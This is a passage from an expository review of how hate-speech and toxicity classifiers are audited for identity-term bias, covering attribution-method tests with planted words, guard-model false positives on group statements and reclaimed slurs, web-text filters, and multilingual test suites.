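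Networks trained on the mixture labelled at least 99.7% of new marked texts correctly, compared with 50% for networks trained on the original data, so the markers must have decided the predictions. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed. In harder versions, a marker counted only if another special word was also present, or the order of two markers decided the label.

The researchers then checked whether each attribution method ranked the planted words highest. Besides LIME, they tested three gradient-based methods, which measure how sharply the score responds to small changes in the numbers that represent a word. The table gives precision for the toxicity data, where 1 means the method always ranked the planted words first. With two planted words, a method that always finds only one scores 0.5. The LSTM is an older kind of network that processes a text word by word.

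| Method | BERT, one marker | BERT, marker in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one marker | LSTM, marker in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, overall size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

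The best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM. Small choices also had large effects. The methods in the first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they combine hundreds of numbers into one score per word. LIME's precision for a single marker in BERT fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when it used 100 altered copies instead of 3,000.

A method that finds a single planted word every time can still miss one word of a two-word cue. This is a concern for hate speech, where a group name often matters in combination with another word. Real identity terms such as "Muslim" are probably harder to detect than the planted words, which predict the label perfectly. The study did not test Shapley values, and each result comes from a single training run.

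Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations also raise false alarms. Their images included hand X-rays in which a hospital tag appeared on every picture from one age group. One network learned to rely on the tag and another did not. They confirmed this by adding the tag to new X-rays and checking whether each network's prediction changed.

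Four gradient-based methods highlighted the tag in the network that relied on it, but they also partly highlighted it in the network that ignored it. Their similarity to the correct explanation was 0.65 to 0.81 in the first network and 0.46 to 0.61 in the second. If this carries over to text, an attribution method might highlight "Muslim" even when a classifier doesn't depend on the word.

The same team asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend an image classifier for use. Among people not warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a faulty model was 3 with any of three types of explanation and 4 with none. The explanations made these people a little more cautious, but no group clearly rejected the faulty model. Among people who had been warned, only those given a method that tests for a named concept rejected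 it, with a median rating of 2.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods when the cue is unknown, and concludes that some may be effective. Identity terms are an easier case because auditors already suspect them. Someone checking a classifier for bias against Muslims knows which word to look for, but few people would have thought to check "commentator" in the tweets about football.

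### Concepts in place of words

Recent work often looks for concepts instead of words, since a text can be hateful without containing any listed word. *xList-Hate* (2026) has a language model answer a checklist of questions about a text, then uses a decision tree to classify the text from the answers. A few questions dominated the decisions across datasets. The question about explicit slurs had more influence with larger language models, possibly because those models recognise rarer slurs.

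The tree shows which answers led to a verdict, but not how the language model reached each answer. The presence of a group's name could still lead the model to answer that a text attacks the group. Asking the model for its reasons wouldn't settle this, since the rationales in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* are only stated criteria, which may not be the ones used.

Sparse autoencoders look inside the language model. At each word, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers, x, and the autoencoder converts it into a much longer list, most of which is zero:

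h = σ(Wx + b)

Training sets the matrix W and the constants b, and the function σ sets small or negative values to zero. Researchers hope that each entry of h corresponds to one recognisable concept. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) applies the technique to text classifiers.

To find toxicity features, *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) passed a string of profane and derogatory words through the autoencoder. It kept the five features that responded most strongly and the ten that responded to the most words, then discarded irrelevant ones by hand. This left three to eight features per layer for each selection rule. The aim was to make a language model's own output less toxic. In a bias audit, this search could easily miss a feature that responds to "gay" in harmless text and also pushes a classifier towards "toxic", because it started from a list of bad words.

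### When attributions and word counts agree

Agreement is guaranteed for naive Bayes, which learns only from word counts. In the version that counts every use of a word, the word's weight is

ln [ f(w, hate) / f(w, other) ]

where f is the word's relative frequency under each label. Apart from the base of the logarithm, this is the hate score that de Gibert and colleagues calculated for Stormfront words. An auditor who finds the same words at the top of both lists has done the same calculation twice.

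A neural network could ignore a frequent word, so agreement between its explanations and the keyword counts is more informative. The agreement suggests that the network picked up the cue, but it doesn't show that the cue is a good one, because a biased search would produce the same agreement. The Bengali comments that GPT-4.1 wrote are an extreme case, and Nipu and colleagues discount the agreement on them for this reason.

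Counts and attributions can differ for several reasons. The word may be missing from the keyword table, as with the RoBERTa model from Steed and colleagues, which still rated "gay" toxic after training on comments that never mentioned it. The network may have learned from fragments of words, as with "nitrous". The attribution may also be wrong. In the planted-word experiment, gradient times input missed the single marker in 59% of the toxicity texts for BERT, although the marker decided the label. An auditor who saw "Muslim" high in the keyword table and low in that attribution could wrongly conclude that the classifier had not learned the skew.

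Texts outside the training collection, such as the news articles that Kennedy and colleagues collected, provide more independent evidence. So do edits that test an attribution directly, such as adding the word "christianity".

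## Audits of moderation systems whose training data are closed

A keyword table requires the labelled comments used to train the classifier. Outsiders don't have these comments for most systems that now moderate text, and some systems were trained without any. For example, a general-purpose language model can judge posts by following a written instruction, but it was trained on text without hate labels, so auditors can't compare how often a word appears in hateful and non-hateful training comments.

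Guard models learn from labelled examples, and some developers publish theirs. The training data of WildGuard and Aegis, two open guard models, overlap with public benchmarks of the same names, though those benchmarks consist mostly of requests to chatbots. A keyword table would cover only part of what a guard model learned, because the model starts from a pretrained language model that may already have associations with group names, as RoBERTa did with "gay" in the experiments by Steed and colleagues.

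Commercial filters are usually even more closed. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Jigsaw published some datasets and its own bias tests, but it didn't fully document where the training comments came from, who labelled them or how. Researchers could therefore measure Perspective's bias against a group but couldn't tell whether it came from sampling, annotation or actual usage.

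Auditors of closed systems can't count keywords in the training data, so they choose a set of texts, run them through the system and look at what it flags. The results depend heavily on which texts they choose.

### Perspective's scores and its closure

In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. They connect this to "mock impoliteness", the friendly insults LGBTQ people exchange to cope with hostility.

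The comparison doesn't show that group names affected Perspective's scores. A white nationalist can get a low toxicity score by arguing politely for expelling a minority, and an account's overall score also depends on the writer's vocabulary, topics and tone.

Jigsaw will close Perspective on December 31, 2026. It stopped accepting requests for access after February, so only existing users can still use the service. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. After the closure, researchers will still be able to count words in those texts and compare their scores, but they won't be able to replace an identity term in a sentence and get a new score.

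Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every update. Hartmann and colleagues report that another team rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A keyword table of the flagged prompts would have changed too, even though the prompts were the same.

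### Harmless statements about groups

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four guard models on about 1,400 texts from seven public benchmarks. Roughly half of the texts in each benchmark are harmful. One benchmark, ToxiGen, contains machine-written statements about social groups, many of them hostile without using a slur. Hu took 100 statements that human raters scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for toxicity and 100 that they scored 1 or 2.

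The table gives the results for the general-purpose models. The last column shows each model's average false positive rate on the other six benchmarks, which cover subjects such as dangerous requests and moral judgements.

| Model | Harmless statements about groups flagged | Hateful statements about groups missed | Harmless texts flagged, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 1% | 83% |
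| Mistral-7B | 61% | 0% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33% | 2% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 28% | 16% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1% | 72% | 11% |

Llama flagged 94% of the texts about a group, but it also flagged 83% of the others, so the 94% alone is not evidence of severe identity-term bias. Mistral has the largest difference between the two rates, but it also flagged 65% of the harmless texts in one of the other benchmarks, so the subject of the texts may explain some of the difference.

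The answer format also affected the results. Hu asked the models to answer (A) to flag a text and (B) to pass it, then repeated part of the test with the letters swapped. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama's false positive rate fell from 97% to 33% after the swap. Hu didn't repeat the swap on ToxiGen, but some of the 94% is probably due to a tendency to answer A.

Llama and Mistral both flagged one of the harmless statements, in which the writer describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. The statement contains no identity term, so an auditor who searched the flagged texts for group names would not find it.

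The guard models had average false positive rates between 4% and 19%, compared with 33% for the general-purpose models on the same benchmarks, but they missed between 11% and 50% of the harmful texts. Hu doesn't report the guard models' results on ToxiGen separately or break any results down by group, so the audit can't show whether they treat statements about Muslims differently from statements about women. The six general-purpose models are also small and mostly date from 2023 and 2024. A newer model that Hu ran for reference, gpt-5.4-mini, flagged 10% of the harmless texts across all seven benchmarks and missed 19% of the harmful ones.

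### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are a harder test because the same word can be friendly or hostile. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, a homophobic slur and a sexist one. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. By majority vote, about 59% of the uses were reclaimed and the rest derogatory.

Chance and Chang ran the posts through four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3) and four general-purpose models. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one, so an audit that measured only missed abuse would find almost no errors. Since all 300 posts contain a slur, the flag rates alone can't show that the slurs caused the flags. But WildGuard doesn't flag everything, since it flagged only 13% of the harmless texts in Hu's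 test.

Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the homophobic slur at high rates, nearly always as hate. Its published policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of personal characteristics. Friendly use among members of a group doesn't fit that definition, so someone judging the system by its written policy would expect these posts to pass.

The systems' agreement with the community annotators was low, with a kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every system agreed with them less often than expected by chance. Labeling every post as reclaimed would be right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only when the prompt included definitions of the two kinds of use.

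Part of the disagreement arises because the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, while the guard models and the shorter prompt included no such assumption. WildGuard is also meant for requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Real moderation systems often don't know who wrote a post either, though.

ShieldGemma takes its policy as written text, so Chance and Chang added a statement to it that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory uses. For the n-word it fell by 0.15 and 0.13, so the statement hardly helped the model distinguish the two uses of that word. ShieldGemma's F1 on reclaimed uses still rose from 0.45 to 0.64, because most of the posts were reclaimed and lower scores let more of them through. A site that made this change would probably also let through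 more abuse.

### Filters for web text and a sexual-word blocklist

Developers also filter the web pages that language models learn from. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these filters with three guard models on sentences from Common Crawl. Two of the filters are word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual vocabulary, and the other two are trained classifiers. The sexual vocabulary list flags any sentence that contains a listed word, whatever the context.

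Two of the guard models, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, agreed more with the blocklist (kappa 0.50 for both) than with the third, Llama Guard 3 (0.34 and 0.30). Their kappa with each other was 0.60. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that guard models' decisions are strongly associated with the words on the list. The association doesn't show that the models rely on those words, because a model that interpreted every sentence correctly and flagged sexual content would also agree with a list of sexual words.

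The same problem affects their results by group. The table gives the share of sentences each system flagged among those mentioning each group.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual-word blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
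| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The blocklist and all three guard models flagged sentences about transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences about cisgender people. The blocklist can only produce this gap if the sentences about transgender people contain more of the listed words. The list may include terms for transgender people, or the sentences may more often come from sexual pages. If the topic is the reason, a guard model that ignored gender could produce a similar gap. The name of any individual found in Wikidata was also counted as a mention of that person's gender, so a page about an adult film actress could add to the figures for women.

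The sample makes the rates even harder to interpret. According to the paper, they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. If so, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but for men they add up to 77%. Either way, the sample is missing sentences that passed the filters, and almost half of its sentences mentioning men contain a word from a sexual blocklist, far more than in ordinary web text.

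Comparing two groups using only flagged sentences can make the group that is flagged less look worse off. Suppose the web sample has 10,000 sentences about each group. The filters together flag 100 sentences about group A, 77 of them because of the blocklist, and 1,000 about group B, 485 of them because of the blocklist. The blocklist accounts for 77% of the flagged sentences about group A and 48.5% of those about group B, but it flags 0.8% of all sentences about group A and 4.9% of those about group B.

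The figures for mentions of Central America are the most extreme. The blocklist flagged 99.3% of them, Llama Guard 95.9% and Qwen3Guard 98.7%, while the slur list flagged 0.2%. Such uniform results suggest that many of the sentences came from one kind of page, perhaps adult sites that advertise by nationality. The rates don't show whether the filters reacted to the region or to the advertising.

Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by the filters and 91.3% of those flagged by the guard models. These aren't error rates for hate speech, because the students were deciding whether a document should stay in a training collection. They sometimes kept an escort advertisement because they thought removing it would make sex workers less visible. Stranisci and colleagues had also oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed.

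### A word list and four models in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues avoided the sampling problem by using test cases with known labels, from HateCheck and its multilingual version. For each language, they compared harmless cases that resemble hate speech with hateful cases that contain no slur, profanity or explicit insult. They tested three guard models, a toxicity classifier and HurtLex, a lexicon of offensive words built largely by translating an Italian list.

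Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 fell short of native speakers. Three of the other four were in French, where the annotators had labelled 55% of the harmless cases hateful and so were easier to match. The table gives the two error rates for three of the systems in four languages.

| Language | Lexicon: harmless flagged | Lexicon: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
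|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% | 60.7% | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 30.6% | 83.4% | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 4.3% | 100% | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0% | 100% | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The lexicon is the only system here whose rule anyone can read, and it shows what happens when identity terms count as evidence of hate. Most of the implicit hate it caught contained a word such as "gay" or "black", and the same words produced its false positives. In English, it was worse than chance at separating implicit hate from harmless text, with a balanced accuracy of 0.43. Adding common words back to the list caught more hate but raised the share of harmless English cases flagged to 70.2%.

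The lexicon's 0% false-positive rate for Hindi would look like perfect fairness in an audit that measured only false positives. The lexicon matched nothing because its Hindi words are in Devanagari script and the test cases are in Latin script. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard also flagged fewer harmless cases and missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language.

Averaged over nine languages, the AUC rose from 0.65 for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, barely better than chance. These are guard models for chatbots, so the test is outside their intended use. The paper was also written by three people who founded or advise a company that sells the behaviour-based kind of detection it recommends, although none of the company's products were tested.

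Their simulations show that an audit can find differences between languages by chance alone. If a system makes errors on exactly 10% of cases in each of ten languages, and the auditor tests 100 cases per language, the measured error rates of the best and worst languages will differ by 9.2 percentage points on average. With 400 cases each, the gap is still 4.6 points. An audit of ten identity groups would have the same problem.

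### Counting words in flagged texts

Without training data, an auditor could still make a keyword table from the texts that a closed system flags, but the table would depend as much on the sample's topics as on the system's rule. Stranisci and colleagues report that when Llama Guard 3 classified web sentences that had passed all four filters, 35% of its flags were for intellectual property and 34% for privacy. When Chance and Chang gave the same model posts containing slurs, nearly all of its flags were for hate.

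The effect is easy to reproduce with one word. Suppose a system always flags 30% of posts containing "gay" and 5% of other posts, and an auditor runs 10,000 posts from each of two sites through it.

| | News site | LGBTQ forum |
|---|---|---|
| Posts containing "gay" | 100 | 2,000 |
| Flagged posts containing "gay" | 30 | 600 |
| Other flagged posts | 495 | 400 |
| Share of flagged posts that contain "gay" | 6% | 60% |
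| Share of posts containing "gay" that the system flags | 30% | 30% |
| PMI of "gay" with being flagged | 2.5 | 1.6 |

In a keyword table built from flagged posts, "gay" would be well down the list for the news site and probably near the top for the forum, although the system treats the word identically on both. Like the Korean keyword table, this one leaves out the posts that passed. Counting them as well shows that the system flags 30% of posts containing "gay" on both sites. PMI also takes them into account, but it still differs between the sites because it divides by the overall flag rate, which is higher on the forum.

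A 30% flag rate doesn't measure bias. If 30 of 100 posts on a news site are abusive and the system flags exactly those, it makes no errors. If all 2,000 posts on a forum are friendly and the system flags 30% of them, it makes 600 errors. To tell these cases apart, someone has to read the flagged posts and a sample of those that passed. Reading only the flagged posts gives the share of flags that are wrong, but not the share of harmless posts that the system flags.

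Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, an undocumented limit. A keyword count over longer flagged comments would therefore include words that had no effect on the score.

Language models can also explain their verdicts, and auditors can count the words in the explanations. Chance and Chang did this for five systems using TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it is frequent in a text and less if it occurs in many texts. "Positive" had the highest score in several lists for derogatory verdicts, because the models kept writing that there was no sign of positive intent. After they added definitions to the prompt, words from the definitions filled the lists. "Reclamatory", which was in the longer prompt, became the top term for derogatory uses of the n-word. One model's list for reclaimed uses of that word was based on only three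 explanations. Chance and Chang also scored reclaimed and derogatory verdicts separately, so a high score doesn't mean that a word is more typical of one verdict than of the other.
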